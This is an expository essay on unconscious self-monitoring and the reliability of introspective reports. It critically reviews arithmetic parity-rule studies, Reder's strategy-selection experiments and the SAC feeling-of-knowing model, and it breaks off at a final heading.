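# Unconscious self-monitoring of reasoning and the reliability of introspective reports

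## What self-monitoring, awareness and introspective report mean

*Metacognition* is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing that a method is failing and switching to another. *Introspection* is a person's access to their own mental life. Experiments since the 1980s have cast doubt on whether the two always go together, and so on whether everyone who changes method during a task can say so and explain why. People shift between methods according to how well each has been working, and many cannot report afterwards that they did.

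Lemaire (2010) reports in *Executive functions and strategic aspects of arithmetic performance* that people reject the false equation 4 × 38 = 153 faster than 4 × 38 = 154, even though 153 is closer to the correct product, 152. The usual explanation is parity. A product must be even if either of its multipliers is even, so people can reject 153 without multiplying, but not 154. In *Do people combine the parity- and five-rule checking strategies in product verification?*, Masse and Lemaire also found that people use this rule. The advantage of odd answers is larger when most of the equations in the list are of this sort (Lemaire, 2010).

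Suppose a student works through a long list of these equations, and parity can settle a larger share of them in the second half. She starts to reject more of them at a glance. Does anything in her mind keep track of how well the glance has been working? If so, is she aware of it? And when she later describes how she did the task, does her description draw on that record or on something else, such as a general idea of how people do arithmetic?

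The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answers to the others are no. The student may be told about the parity rule after the task and say, "I suppose I must have noticed that some of them were odd." She would be right, but she would have inferred this from the rule and the list, as a stranger could, without drawing on any record in her own mind. An experimenter who checks only whether reports are true will miss the difference between this kind of inference and introspection.

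### Monitoring and control

The standard vocabulary comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a paper on how people manage their own learning and remembering. The psychologist Asher Koriat writes in his handbook chapter *Metacognition and Consciousness* that most researchers in the field adopted the paper's framework. The entry *Metacognition* in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* still presents it in the same three points.

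Nelson and Narens split mental processes into two levels. The object-level does the task, such as multiplying, reading or searching memory. The meta-level contains a working model of what the object-level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, which updates the model. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta-level starts, continues or stops an activity. They compare the two flows to the separate earpiece and mouthpiece of a telephone handset. Sending a command yields no information about what happened next, so a system that exercises control also needs monitoring.

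The meta-level has a model of the object-level, but not the reverse. In one of Nelson and Narens's examples, two department chairmen exchange information about their departments, but neither is "meta" to the other. Nelson and Narens also allow for monitoring without control, as with a time traveller who may watch history but not alter it.

In the arithmetic case, the object-level either multiplies 4 by 38 or checks whether the proposed answer is odd. If the scheme fits, the meta-level holds an estimate of how useful the parity check has been lately and directs the object-level to try it first. Nelson and Narens proposed something similar for a student preparing for an examination, a "metacognitive library" containing an estimate of how quickly each strategy would lead to learning for each kind of material. If the library recorded success instead of speed of learning, it would contain *success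 rates*, where a strategy's success rate is the share of recent problems on which it would work.

Nelson and Narens defined monitoring and control purely by the direction in which information flows, so neither requires the person to feel or notice anything. To study monitoring, however, they relied mainly on people's reports about their own introspections, while they could study control through behaviour, such as the time a person spends on each item. This was reasonable for their purposes, but a researcher who measures monitoring only by asking people about it will find only the monitoring they can report. Researchers would have to detect any other kind, if it exists, through its effects on control.

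Later definitions differ on this point. Koriat (2000), in *The Feeling of Knowing*, defines monitoring as the subjective assessment of one's own knowledge. Spehn and Reder (2000), in *The Unconscious Feeling of Knowing*, a reply to Koriat, define it as the collection of information about one's knowledge and performance. Calling the assessment "subjective" comes close to assuming that monitoring is conscious. Spehn and Reder's broader definition leaves open whether it can be unconscious, so it is the better starting point.

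### Strategies, awareness and access

In this literature, a *strategy* is a procedure for reaching a goal in a task, even if the person did not choose it deliberately or does not know about it. Researchers can therefore look for strategies without asking people to report them. When people have to produce an answer, researchers can watch for outward signs such as counting on fingers. Judging an equation true or false gives researchers little to observe, so, as Lemaire explains, they infer the strategy from patterns of speed and accuracy. Someone who multiplies in full must read the equation, calculate the product, compare it with the proposed answer and decide. Someone who checks parity (whether the answer should be odd or even) skips the calculation, so a quick "false" suggests that they used this shortcut. Lemaire writes that people "realize" that the parities differ, but response times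 cannot establish this, because they are only evidence of which procedure people used, and people can use a procedure without noticing.

In the experiments, *awareness* means being able to report something when an experimenter asks about it. Reder uses the same criterion in *Metacognition and Implicit Memory* (1996), which treats implicit memory as the influence of past experience on behaviour without the person being able to report that influence. A statement that participants were "unaware" therefore needs to specify what they were unaware of. The student might know that she was looking out for odd answers but not that such equations had become more common. Or she might have noticed the change in the equations but not that she had started looking out for odd answers.

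A report can give evidence of *conscious access*. A state is conscious in this sense when it is available for report, reasoning and deliberate control. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished access from felt experience in a 1995 paper, using the example of a person deep in conversation who suddenly realises that a drill has been pounding outside for some time. On Block's reading, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at the moment of realising. Other philosophers dispute this reading, but the distinction is useful either way. A participant who cannot report that a success rate has changed lacks access to the change when the experimenter asks. She may have felt something earlier, such as a slight sense that the equations had become easier, but experiments built on reports are poorly placed to establish whether she did.

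The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes that philosophers have often thought introspective knowledge particularly secure, perhaps even immune to sceptical doubt, although no simple characterisation of introspection is widely accepted. Cognitive scientists tend to be more cautious about introspective reports. The entry on introspection in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* describes it as the ability to express the results of metacognitive monitoring, and recommends treating what people say as data rather than taking it at face value. By that definition, a sincere statement that draws on no monitoring is not introspection, but nobody can tell from a statement's wording whether it draws on monitoring. It is therefore safer to count as an introspective report any statement people make about their own current or recent mental states or processes, and to treat its source as an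 open question.

Nelson and Narens took much the same attitude. They regarded people as "imperfect measuring devices" of their own minds and compared introspection to a telescope. Early astronomers trusted what they saw through the telescope, whereas a specialist in optics examines the instrument to learn where it distorts. The distortions can be large. In one experiment, Nelson and a colleague told students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but the students later recalled 49 per cent. Nelson and Narens also stressed, as earlier critics of introspection had not, that people act on their introspections whether or not these are accurate. The students, for example, stopped studying when they felt sure they would recall the items.

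### When behaviour and report diverge

The main evidence for monitoring without awareness is a *dissociation*, in which a person's behaviour varies with some variable but their report does not. For example, when the share of equations that parity can settle goes up, the student's response times change to match, but she says that nothing changed. If her behaviour reflects information that is missing from her report, then something in her registered that information without her having access to it.

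Koriat points to familiar dissociations of this kind. In blindsight, people deny seeing things that they nevertheless respond to, so their behaviour shows that the visual information has registered. In implicit memory, people retain something from the past without knowing that they do. The tip-of-the-tongue state is the reverse. People are convinced that they know a name but cannot produce it, and their conviction predicts moderately well whether they will recall or recognise the name later. People can therefore report knowing a name before they can produce it, so report does not always lag behind behaviour.

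A dissociation can still mislead if the person was aware of something but the experimenter asked about it badly. The question may have come too late, when the student had forgotten what she noticed twenty minutes earlier. It may have been too vague: asked whether she saw "any pattern", she might not think a run of odd answers worth mentioning. Or she may have had a hunch but been too unsure to report it. Spehn and Reder considered whether their participants had been aware of the changes so briefly that they had forgotten them by the end. They replied that this would raise serious doubt about whether the participants had been conscious of the changes at all. That reply is too quick, because people forget most of their passing thoughts within minutes, and nobody concludes that they never had them. It would be odd for every participant to forget completely, but the way to rule that out is to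 ask sooner.

The other possibility is that something else drove the behaviour. A product of two whole numbers is odd only when both are odd, which happens for a quarter of all pairs, so odd products are uncommon. A student who had merely come to distrust odd answers would quickly reject 153 without looking at the 4 or the 38. If the experimenter then asked whether she had used the parity of the multipliers, she would correctly say no. The apparent gap between what she did and what she said would come from the experimenter's wrong theory of what she did. Experimenters can test for this by including true equations with odd products, such as 7 × 39 = 273. Someone who only distrusts odd products should hesitate over these, but someone who applies the parity rule properly should not.

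The success rate raises the same problem. A student who repeated whatever worked on the previous equation would also use the parity check more often as the share of equations suited to it rose. Her behaviour would follow the rate even though her mind kept no running estimate of it, and she could truthfully deny having one. So a convincing dissociation needs both a report question about the information that guides the behaviour and good grounds for thinking that this information does guide it.

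Even then, people can disagree about what the dissociation shows. The psychologists Whittlesea and Dorken, writing in 1997 about the related field of implicit learning, objected to dividing knowledge into implicit and explicit kinds according to whether people know they have it. They argued that the same knowledge can serve two purposes, and that people may manage to use it for one and not the other. On this view, the student has a single body of knowledge about the equations, which she can use to answer them but cannot readily use to describe them. This is a weaker claim than that she has a hidden monitor with its own private records, and the dissociation alone fits both equally well.

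### From conscious metacognition to implicit control

Scientific psychology began with introspection as its main method. By 1899 its advocates were setting rules for careful inner observation, but the method could not settle disputes such as whether thoughts can occur without sensory imagery, because each side had only its own introspections as evidence. Pure introspectionism had been abandoned by the 1920s. When cognitive psychology emerged in the 1950s, introspection became one of many mental faculties researchers might study, but distrust of it persisted. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people typically lack introspective access to the processes behind their judgements. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* dates introspection's return to respectability to the early 2000s, but Nelson and Narens thought in 1990 that a revival, on stricter terms, had begun about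 a decade earlier.

Research on metacognition developed during that period of distrust. The developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the term "metamemory" in 1971, and much of the early work traced how children's abilities to manage their own memory change with age, partly in the hope of teaching those abilities. Researchers largely assumed that these abilities were conscious because, as Koriat explains, being conscious of something seems to involve knowing that one knows it, which is already a form of monitoring. Control seemed just as closely tied to consciousness. In the psychologist Daniel Schacter's 1989 model, for example, only what reaches consciousness can influence voluntary activity.

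In the 1980s Lynne Reder, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, found that people answering questions quickly changed strategy when the strategies' success rates changed. This contradicted the accepted view, which she recalls in *Factors that Affect Strategy Selection in Question Answering*, that people search memory first and turn to calculation or inference only as a back-up. She was more surprised, she writes in *Implicit vs. Explicit (or unconscious vs. conscious) Strategy Adaptivity*, that people were unaware of the rates and of the strategies, and assumed that they had always searched memory first.

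In 1996 Reder edited a volume that brought together research on metacognition and implicit memory. Its contributors disagreed, as passages quoted in Koriat's *Metamemory* (1998) show. Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby wrote that they had long thought the two topics were unrelated, before deciding that they were "so similar as to not be separate topics". The feeling of knowing is the sense that an answer is in memory before one has retrieved it. Margaret Funnell and two colleagues called judging this feeling a "classic, almost definitional, explicit task", whereas Reder and Christian Schunn held that a rapid version of it is implicit.

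*Metacognition Does Not Imply Awareness*, a chapter by Reder and Schunn (1996), has a subtitle stating that implicit learning and memory govern strategy choice, which is a much stronger claim than the title. One sound case of monitoring that people cannot report would establish the title's claim. The subtitle is about how people choose strategies in general, so it would be true only if such cases were typical.

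Koriat takes a position between the camps. He holds that the feeling of knowing has unconscious origins but is itself conscious, and that it guides deliberate action as a conscious feeling. Spehn and Reder asked in reply why a feeling was needed, when monitoring might produce an unconscious output that feeds directly into an unconscious control process. They didn't take sides on whether the word "metacognition" implies awareness. In their view, strategy selection is usually an unconscious metacognitive process or, if metacognition requires awareness by definition, an implicit process that needs another name.

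## Choosing a strategy by how often it has worked

Spehn and Reder's first evidence for strategy selection without awareness is an experiment that Reder published in 1987. People read short stories and then judged whether statements about them were plausible. Suppose a story included the sentence "Anna missed the last train". Readers can accept that sentence by remembering it, which Reder calls direct retrieval. To accept "Anna got home late", they have to reason from what they know of the story. They might also be able to accept the sentence about the train by reasoning, without searching their memory for it.

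Reder already knew from a 1982 study that people mix these strategies. As she and Schunn describe in *Bringing Together the Psychometric and Strategy Worlds*, she asked one group whether a sentence had appeared in a story and another group whether it was plausible. People in each group often used the strategy that suited the other group's task, and they relied more on reasoning when some time had passed since they read the story.

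In the 1987 experiment, Reder varied how often retrieval would succeed. For one group, 80% of the plausible statements had appeared word for word in the story, and 80% of the implausible ones contradicted a sentence in the story by changing one critical word. Retrieval could therefore settle 80% of the statements for this group, but only 20% for the other. For the last four stories, it could settle 50% for both groups.

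Reder inferred people's strategies from their response times. Someone who searches memory first should respond quickly when the statement was in the story and slowly when it was not, because she starts reasoning only after the search fails. Having read the exact words should help someone who reasons from the start much less. Spehn and Reder report that the two groups had "remarkably different latency patterns", which reflected different tendencies to search for an exact match before reasoning. The patterns became very similar over the last four stories.

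This convergence makes it unlikely that one group contained more people who like to search their memories. It also suggests that recent experience counts for more than older experience. A reader who averaged over the whole session would still have had a higher estimate for retrieval if she had started at 80% than at 20%. People may keep a record that gives older results less weight, or they may just repeat what worked in the last few cases.

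Participants reported no awareness of their strategies, the proportion of statements taken from the story, or the change in that proportion. They believed they had always searched memory first, which was probably close to the truth for the 80% group but wrong for the 20% group to the extent that they had turned to reasoning first. Psychologists at the time also believed that people search memory first, so the participants may have been describing how question answering seems like it should work.

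It is less clear how firmly the participants denied noticing anything, because Spehn and Reder do not give the questions or the number of people who answered them. The phrase "reported no awareness" covers both people who denied a change when asked about it and people who merely didn't mention one. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that participants in studies of this kind "tended not to report" a change, so some may have reported one. The experiment is good evidence that people adapt to a strategy's success rate, but weaker evidence that none of them knew it.

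### The parity rule and the five rule

Reder explained the results by proposing two mechanisms of strategy selection, one that responds to the situation, including how well a strategy has been working, and one that responds to the wording of the question. If the first mechanism is general, success rates should also affect strategy choice in tasks without stories, such as arithmetic. Lemaire and Fayol (1995), in *When Plausibility Judgments Supersede Fact Retrieval*, had already used odd and even numbers to study when people judge an equation's plausibility instead of retrieving the answer.

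In *What affects strategy selection in arithmetic?*, Lemaire and Reder (1999) ran three experiments in which people judged whether multiplication equations were true or false. They measured the *parity effect*, which is how much faster and more accurately people reject a false answer with the wrong parity, such as 153 for 4 × 38, than one with the right parity, such as 154.

In the first experiment, the parity effect was larger when both of the multiplied numbers were even, probably because people could then tell from either number that the product must be even. In 4 × 38, for example, either number is enough, but in 4 × 37 someone who starts with the 37 also has to check the 4. The effect was also larger in the second half of the session. People could have become quicker at checking parity with practice, or they could have learned that the check was worth making.

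In the second experiment, the parity effect was larger when a larger share of the false equations broke the parity rule. Practice and the presence of two even numbers again influenced the effect, which was largest when all three conditions coincided. As Reder found with stories, people seem to use a strategy more when it would settle more of the problems.

The third experiment extended the findings to the *five rule*. A multiple of 5 ends in 0 or 5, so 15 × 4 = 62 must be false. Gilles, Masse and Lemaire also studied this rule in *Individual differences in arithmetic strategy use*, varying the share of equations that broke it from one block of the experiment to the next. They found that how far people adapted their use of the rule varied with their arithmetic skill. Both high-skill and low-skill people used it only on large problems. Most adults can remember 3 × 5 at once, so checking the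 last digit would save them little time. Whether a rule is worth using therefore depends both on how often it works and on whether it is quicker than the alternative.

### The cost of checking parity first

Lemaire gives the mean times for false equations in the study with Reder, in milliseconds:

| False equations | Few break parity | 80% break parity | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer has the right parity (4 × 38 = 154) | 2535 | 2742 | +207 |
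| Answer has the wrong parity (4 × 38 = 153) | 2352 | 2390 | +38 |
| Parity effect | 183 | 352 | +169 |

The 80% is probably a share of the false problems, although Lemaire's caption describes it as a share of all problems. A true equation cannot break parity, and Lemaire and Reder describe the proportion as a share of the false problems.

The parity effect almost doubled, even though people took 38 ms longer to reject answers with the wrong parity. The whole increase came from answers with the right parity, which people took 207 ms longer to reject. Lemaire writes that people check parity "more quickly and more often" when many equations break the rule. The mean times give some support to "more often" but none to "more quickly".

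One explanation is that people check parity first and multiply only if the check does not settle the matter. On 4 × 38 = 154, the check wastes time because the person still has to multiply. The more often she checks first, the more often she loses this time. If she instead checked and multiplied at the same time, with neither process slowing the other, an inconclusive check would not delay her answer. Lemaire and Reder also argued against a simple, unbiased competition between strategies. They concluded that people either devote more mental resources to some strategies or have a bias in the order they use them in.

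Checking first cannot explain all of the numbers, however. Leave aside the time it takes to read an equation and respond. Let *c* be the time a parity check takes, *v* the time it takes to multiply and compare the answers, and *p* the share of equations on which a person checks parity first. Her average times should then be:

- for false answers with the right parity: *v* + *pc*
- for false answers with the wrong parity: *pc* + (1 − *p*)*v*

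The parity effect is the difference between these, *pv*, so it grows with *p*. As *p* rises, answers with the right parity take longer to reject because she makes more wasted checks. Answers with the wrong parity should take less time, because each extra check replaces a multiplication with something quicker. If a rise in *p* were the only cause of the changes in the table, *c* would have to be about 1.2 times *v* (207 divided by 169), meaning the shortcut would take longer than the full calculation.

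So something else probably slowed people down when 80% of the false equations broke parity. If, for example, they were 100 ms slower on everything for an unrelated reason, the rest of the pattern would make sense, because checking would have slowed them by 107 ms on answers with the right parity and sped them up by 62 ms on answers with the wrong parity. Response times from the start of the session, before anyone could have learned the proportion, would show whether there was such a difference.

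People may also have learned to expect answers with the right parity to be true. Suppose that half of 100 equations are true, and that 20% of the false ones have the wrong parity. Of the 90 equations with the right parity, 50 are true, or 56%. If 80% of the false ones have the wrong parity instead, only 60 equations have the right parity, and 50 of them, or 83%, are true. A person who has learned this pattern will lean towards "true" when she sees 4 × 38 = 154, which is false but has the right parity, and will take longer to reject it.

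True equations could help to separate these explanations. If people waste time on parity checks, they should be slower to accept 4 × 38 = 152 when many false equations break parity. If they have come to expect "true", they should be faster. Either result would reflect how often false equations have broken the rule, but only slower responses would suggest that people have changed how often they check parity. If they are faster, they may check just as often as before and draw a stronger conclusion from it.

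### Do odd answers just look wrong?

Lochy, Seron and colleagues (2000), in *The odd-even effect in multiplication*, proposed that people do not use the parity rule. Even products are much more common than odd ones, so an answer such as 153 may look wrong just because it is odd. The researchers gave 50 people problems with two even numbers, two odd numbers or one of each. Two odd numbers always have an odd product, so someone who applied parity consistently could reject 7 × 39 = 272 without multiplying. But participants were slow to reject false even answers, including when both multiplied numbers were odd.

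This is strong evidence against the idea that people work out the correct parity for every problem and compare it with the answer, but weaker evidence against the idea that they use a more limited rule. Someone who knows only that an even factor makes the product even can quickly reject 4 × 38 = 153, but the rule does not help her with 7 × 39 = 272. She would be slow on the same problems as Lochy and colleagues' participants.

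The false equation 7 × 39 = 275 would be a better test of the limited rule. If odd answers look unfamiliar, people should reject 275 quickly. If they instead look for an even factor, they will find none and have to multiply.

Lemaire and Reder found a larger parity effect when both of the multiplied numbers were even than when only one was. This is also a problem for the simplest form of the familiarity explanation, because an answer that breaks the parity rule is odd in both cases. Perhaps people are familiar with whole combinations, such as two even numbers followed by an even answer. But then their familiarity includes the parity of the numbers they are multiplying, and is hard to distinguish from an unspoken version of the rule.

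Familiarity with even numbers cannot explain the five rule either. The answer in 15 × 4 = 62 is even, so on this account it should look fairly normal. But Masse and Lemaire found that people reject equations of this type faster than false equations that break neither rule. To see what is wrong with 62, people have to connect its last digit with the 15, either by a rule or by a learned association.

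The effect of proportion is the more important test for monitoring. People's lifelong familiarity with even products, which is the same whichever list of equations they receive, could produce a parity effect, but not one that depends on the list. A list in which more false equations break parity would usually contain more odd answers, because most problems have even products. Seeing more odd answers should, if anything, make them look less strange and reduce the parity effect, but Lemaire and Reder found that the effect grew.

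Someone who favours the familiarity explanation could reply that people learn how far to trust their impression that an answer looks wrong. When more of the false answers are odd, rejecting odd answers on sight settles more of the equations, so people do it more. This reply is reasonable, but it means that people are still adapting to a success rate, only with a cruder strategy than the parity rule. Lochy and colleagues' findings therefore cast much more doubt on which strategy people use than on whether they adjust their use of it.

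Addition would allow a cleaner test. Only half of all sums are even, so a parity effect there could not come from even totals being more common. *The Odd-Even Effect in Addition*, which examines the effect separately for each type of problem, describes it as much less well documented in addition than in multiplication.

### When an equation breaks both rules

If people have several shortcuts, they need some way of choosing one. Masse and Lemaire compared false equations that broke the parity rule, the five rule, both or neither. People rejected equations that broke only the parity rule faster than those that broke neither, and equations that broke only the five rule faster still. They rejected equations that broke both rules no faster and no more accurately than those that broke only the five rule. Masse and Lemaire concluded that people use the most efficient strategy instead of combining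 the two.

This result doesn't require people to estimate how efficient each rule is, though it might suggest that they do. If a person checks both rules at once and nearly always finishes checking the five rule first, a parity violation will make no difference to her response. She will appear to have chosen the better strategy even though she never compared the two rules.

The equations may also be partly responsible. Masse and Lemaire's example of an equation that breaks both rules is 29 × 5 = 142. It multiplies two odd numbers but gives an even answer, which is the type of parity violation that Lochy and colleagues found people slow to reject. If many of the equations were like this one, people may not have detected the parity violation in time to benefit from it.

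Hinault, Tiberghien and Lemaire obtained a different result in *Age-Related Differences in Plausibility-Checking Strategies During Arithmetic Problem Verification Tasks*. Both the young and the older adults in their study performed better when an equation broke both rules. In their example, 5 × 16 = 87, one of the multiplied numbers is even and the answer is odd, so both the limited parity rule and the familiarity explanation would lead people to reject it quickly. Two examples cannot show that this is why the studies disagree, but they make it risky to conclude from Masse and Lemaire's result that people in general use only one rule at a time.

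### A choice the experimenter can see

In all of these experiments, researchers had to infer the strategy from response times. Reder and Schunn avoided this problem with a simulation of air traffic control, in which participants earned points by landing planes. Every 747 needed the long runway, but that runway was also easier to use for other planes, because it took fewer keystrokes and participants did not have to check whether the weather allowed them to use the short one. It made sense to keep the long runway free for 747s only when there were many of them.

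For 57 participants, 747s made up 25% of the planes, then 5%, then 50%. Reder and Schunn counted how often these participants chose the short runway for DC-10s when both runways were open and allowed. DC-10s made up 40% of the planes throughout, so any change in how participants treated them was a response to the rest of the traffic. Most participants adapted, some more than others.

The people who adapted more tended to be better at inductive reasoning, the ability to find a pattern in a set of examples. Working memory and processing speed did not predict adaptation in the same way. This fits the possibility that some participants noticed the change in traffic, since the planes were listed on the screen, and thought about what to do, but the experiment did not test their awareness directly. It shows more clearly than the arithmetic studies that people change strategy when circumstances change,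 but in this task they could easily have done so deliberately.

### What the parity studies show about awareness

The parity studies are often cited in arguments that people choose strategies without awareness. Reder's page at Carnegie Mellon University states that participants in "many other domains" were oblivious to their strategies and to the success rates, and lists the 1999 paper with Lemaire below that statement. It also lists a 2002 chapter by Cary and Reder subtitled *Giving consciousness too much credit*. The page does not report what participants in the parity studies were asked or how they answered.

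Lemaire and Reder's summary of their three experiments covers speed and accuracy but mentions no test of awareness. Reder and Schunn cite the study only as a case of people adapting to changing proportions. Spehn and Reder, writing a year after it appeared, leave it out of their evidence for unawareness and rely instead on Reder's story experiment, a study of problem solving and a study of visual attention. The omission would be surprising if the parity study had included a good test of awareness with a clear result.

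The participants may have been asked what they had noticed. But the parity effect and its growth measure behaviour, so they cannot show that people are unaware of the rule or of how often it works. There is also less reason to presume unawareness here than in the story experiment, because many adults know that a product is even if any of its factors is even. The participants also took more than two seconds over each equation, which is long enough to look at the last digit on purpose.

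Without participants' answers about both the parity check and its success rate, the parity studies are evidence only that participants adapted. The case for unawareness has to rely on experiments such as Reder's with stories, which have at least some reports to compare with the response times.

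## Sensing whether an answer is known before searching for it

A success rate covers a whole run of problems, so it can't be used to distinguish one from another. People also have to judge each problem individually. Most people would have to calculate 17 × 13, but someone who had worked it out several times that morning might remember that the answer is 221. How does she know whether it is worth trying to remember?

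People may not need to know whether an answer is in their memory before they look for it. On the older view that Reder's story experiment challenged, they search memory first. Other psychologists proposed that people start searching and calculating together and use whichever finishes first. Reder suggested instead that people get a quick feeling of knowing from the question and use it to decide whether to search at all. J. T. Hart introduced the standard method for studying this feeling in 1965. As Koriat explains, Hart had already seen that such a signal would save people the effort of searching for information that is not in their memory.

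If judging whether an answer is in memory takes as much work as retrieving it, a person might as well retrieve it. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997) call this a "computational conundrum" in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*. A useful signal therefore has to come from something available before the answer, and the obvious candidate is the question.

Reder had some evidence that people make this choice in advance. In 1987 she found that answering a question took people as long as reporting a choice of strategy and then answering. This is what one would expect if people choose a strategy every time, whether or not anyone asks them to report it.

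### Retrieve or calculate within 850 milliseconds

In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) looked for the source of the signal by repeatedly showing people two-digit arithmetic problems. Participants had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving and calculating the answer, which was meant to be too short to retrieve it first. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. Correct retrievals earned much more than correct calculations. Without a strong incentive to retrieve, participants could have calculated every answer, since all the problems were new at the start.

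In the first experiment, many participants chose "retrieve" for all the additions and then quickly added the numbers. In the second, Reder and Ritter replaced addition with an invented operation called "sharp", written #. To work out 52 # 34, a participant adds the tens digits (8) and the units digits (6), multiplies the two sums, triples the product (144), and gives the last two digits (44).

Participants could usually retrieve the answer when they said they would, and usually could not when they chose to calculate. But Reder and Ritter also included familiar problems with the operator switched. Someone who had seen 17 × 13 many times might now see 17 # 13, whose answer is 60. Participants could not remember the answers to these problems because they had never seen them before. Yet they chose "retrieve" as often for switched problems as for the ones they had practised, which suggests that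 their feeling of knowing depended on the numbers on the screen.

This rules out the idea that people sensed the correct answer early, but they could still have sensed a wrong one. For example, a participant who misread 17 # 13 as 17 × 13 might have pressed "retrieve" because they felt they were about to recall 221.

### Familiar problems with unfamiliar answers

Schunn and colleagues designed an experiment to separate familiarity with a problem from familiarity with its answer. They recruited 25 people and analysed data from 20, leaving out four who hardly ever chose to retrieve an answer from memory and one who did not finish. A quarter of the trials used special problems, which participants could answer on only two of every seven showings on average. On the other five, the screen went blank as soon as they chose a strategy. Participants therefore saw these problems often but had few chances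 to learn the answers.

If the feeling of knowing comes from partly recalling an answer, showing people a problem they don't answer should not affect the feeling, because it strengthens no answer. If the feeling comes from familiarity with the problem, every showing should increase it, whether or not people answered.

The results favoured the familiarity explanation. Participants knew the answers to only about 10% of the special problems, compared with 26% of the ordinary ones. But when Schunn and colleagues compared problems on which people had spent the same total time, they found that people chose "retrieve" equally often for both types. Among the special problems alone, people chose "retrieve" more often the more times they had seen a problem, but the number of times they had answered it had no such effect. Seeing a problem more often did not speed up their answers, so people were probably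 not rehearsing the answers in the moment before the screen went blank.

The comparison by total time does not control for the number of showings. A showing without an answer is short, so people must have seen a special problem more often than an ordinary one to have spent as long on it, and the extra showings could have made up for the missing answers. When Schunn and colleagues analysed all the problems together, the number of times people had answered a problem predicted their choices even after accounting for the number of showings. They attributed this to people spending longer on a problem when they answer it. That may be right, but the experiment provides better evidence that exposure to the problem matters than that exposure to the answer does not.

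The scoring also affects what pressing "retrieve" means. A correct retrieval earned 50 points and a correct calculation 5. Participants calculated correctly about nine times in ten, so calculating earned an average of about 4.5 points a problem, and trying to retrieve had a higher expected score whenever the chance of success was above 9%. Someone could sensibly press "retrieve" on little more than a hunch. Participants were more cautious than this, and about two-thirds of their retrieval attempts produced the correct answer. Still, their choices show only which problems seemed more promising to them, not that they were ever convinced they knew an answer.

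A second experiment tested whether the effect lasts overnight. Participants practised one set of problems, and the next day Schunn and colleagues mixed switched versions of them into a new set. People chose "retrieve" slightly more often for the switched versions of problems they had seen most often, but the differences were not statistically significant. The differences came close to significance when the researchers excluded seven people who had almost always or almost never chosen "retrieve".

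Schunn and colleagues put more weight on another result. How often a person chose "retrieve" for a problem on the first day strongly predicted their choice on its switched version the next day, while how often they actually retrieved the answer did not. But some people choose "retrieve" more readily than others whatever the problem, which alone would link their choices across the two days. Schunn and colleagues do not describe correcting for this, so the evidence for an overnight effect is suggestive at best.

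### The source activation confusion model

Schunn and colleagues used a computer model called *source of activation confusion*, or SAC, to explain how familiarity could produce a choice so quickly. The model represents memory as a network with a node for each number, operator, whole problem and answer. For example, the nodes for 17, × and 13 link to the node for the problem 17 × 13, which links to the node for its answer, 221.

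Each problem node has a base strength, *B*, which grows with every showing and fades with time:

*B* = *c* × (*t*₁⁻ᵈ + *t*₂⁻ᵈ + …)

Here *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the numbers of trials since each showing. Schunn and colleagues set *c* to 5 and *d* to 0.175. Each showing adds 5 at first, 3.3 after ten trials and 2.2 after a hundred, so memory fades quickly and then more and more slowly.

The strength of a link, *S*, follows the same kind of rule. It depends on how often and how recently the two things it joins have appeared together:

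*S* = *t*₁⁻ᵏ + *t*₂⁻ᵏ + …, with *k* = 0.12

When a problem appears, the nodes for its two numbers and its operator each receive an activation of 50. This spreads along their links, and each link carries a share in proportion to its strength. If a node has three links with strengths of 1, 2 and 3, they carry a sixth, a third and a half of its activation. The activation that reaches a problem node *r* from all the component nodes *s* is:

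Δ*A*ᵣ = Σ *A*ₛ × (*S*ₛᵣ / total strength of all links from *s*)

The model adds this to the problem node's existing activation. A node that receives activation from both numbers ends up much more active than a node that receives it from one, and this intersection is what makes a problem seem familiar. The model then takes the most active problem node, whichever it is, and turns its activation, *A*, into a probability of choosing "retrieve":

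*P* = N[(*A* − *T*) / σ]

N is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of the value in brackets. *T* is the person's threshold, the activation at which she is equally likely to choose either strategy. σ, set to 45, determines how sharply her choices change around that threshold. After each trial, a node's activation moves 80% of the way back to its base strength, so a node with a base strength of 20 and an activation of 60 drops to 28 after one trial and almost to 20 after three.

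Suppose a participant has seen 17 × 13 ten times, at intervals of ten trials, most recently ten trials ago. The sum in the first equation is about 5.2, so the base strength is 26. Suppose also that three-quarters of the activation from 17, and three-quarters of that from 13, goes to this problem. Each number then contributes 37.5. The multiplication sign has links to many problems, so say that a tenth of its activation, or 5, arrives here. With a threshold of 115, close to the average in the first experiment, the model gives these results:

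| On the screen | Base strength | From the numbers | From the operator | Total activation | Chance of "retrieve" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 17 × 13 | 26 | 75 | 5 | 106 | 42% |
| 17 # 13 | 26 | 75 | 0 | 101 | 38% |
| 17 × 29, where 29 is new | 26 | 37.5 | 5 | 68.5 | 15% |

Switching the operator hardly changes the result, because the operator contributes little to it. The node for 17 × 13 is almost as active as before, and the model has no mechanism for detecting that part of the problem does not match. Replacing one of the numbers changes the result much more. Reder and Ritter's participants behaved similarly.

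The model also offers a solution to the puzzle. A person has to read the problem before she can do anything with it, and in the model, reading it is enough to activate the problem node. Activation reaches that node before it reaches the answer, so the feeling of knowing requires no extra processing.

With a separate threshold for each person, the model accounted for 85% of the variance in Reder and Ritter's data. Schunn and colleagues then kept the general settings and changed only the personal ones to fit their own first experiment, where the model accounted for 69%. Much of this fit comes from the thresholds. When the researchers shuffled the model's predictions so that they no longer matched the right problems, they still accounted for 54% of the variance in Reder and Ritter's data, because some people choose "retrieve" more than others.

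Schunn and colleagues also compared SAC with a theory that people choose strategies by their success rates. Their version of this theory accounted for 71% of the variance, but it was a weak version because it assumed that each person's use of retrieval rose in a straight line over the session, regardless of when retrieval had actually worked. The theory's main failure is on individual problems, because a success rate alone cannot explain why people are more inclined to try retrieval on 17 # 13 than on an unfamiliar problem. Schunn and colleagues think that people use both the familiarity of a problem and the recent success of a strategy, but they left adding success rates to the model for later.

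### Familiarity or partial information?

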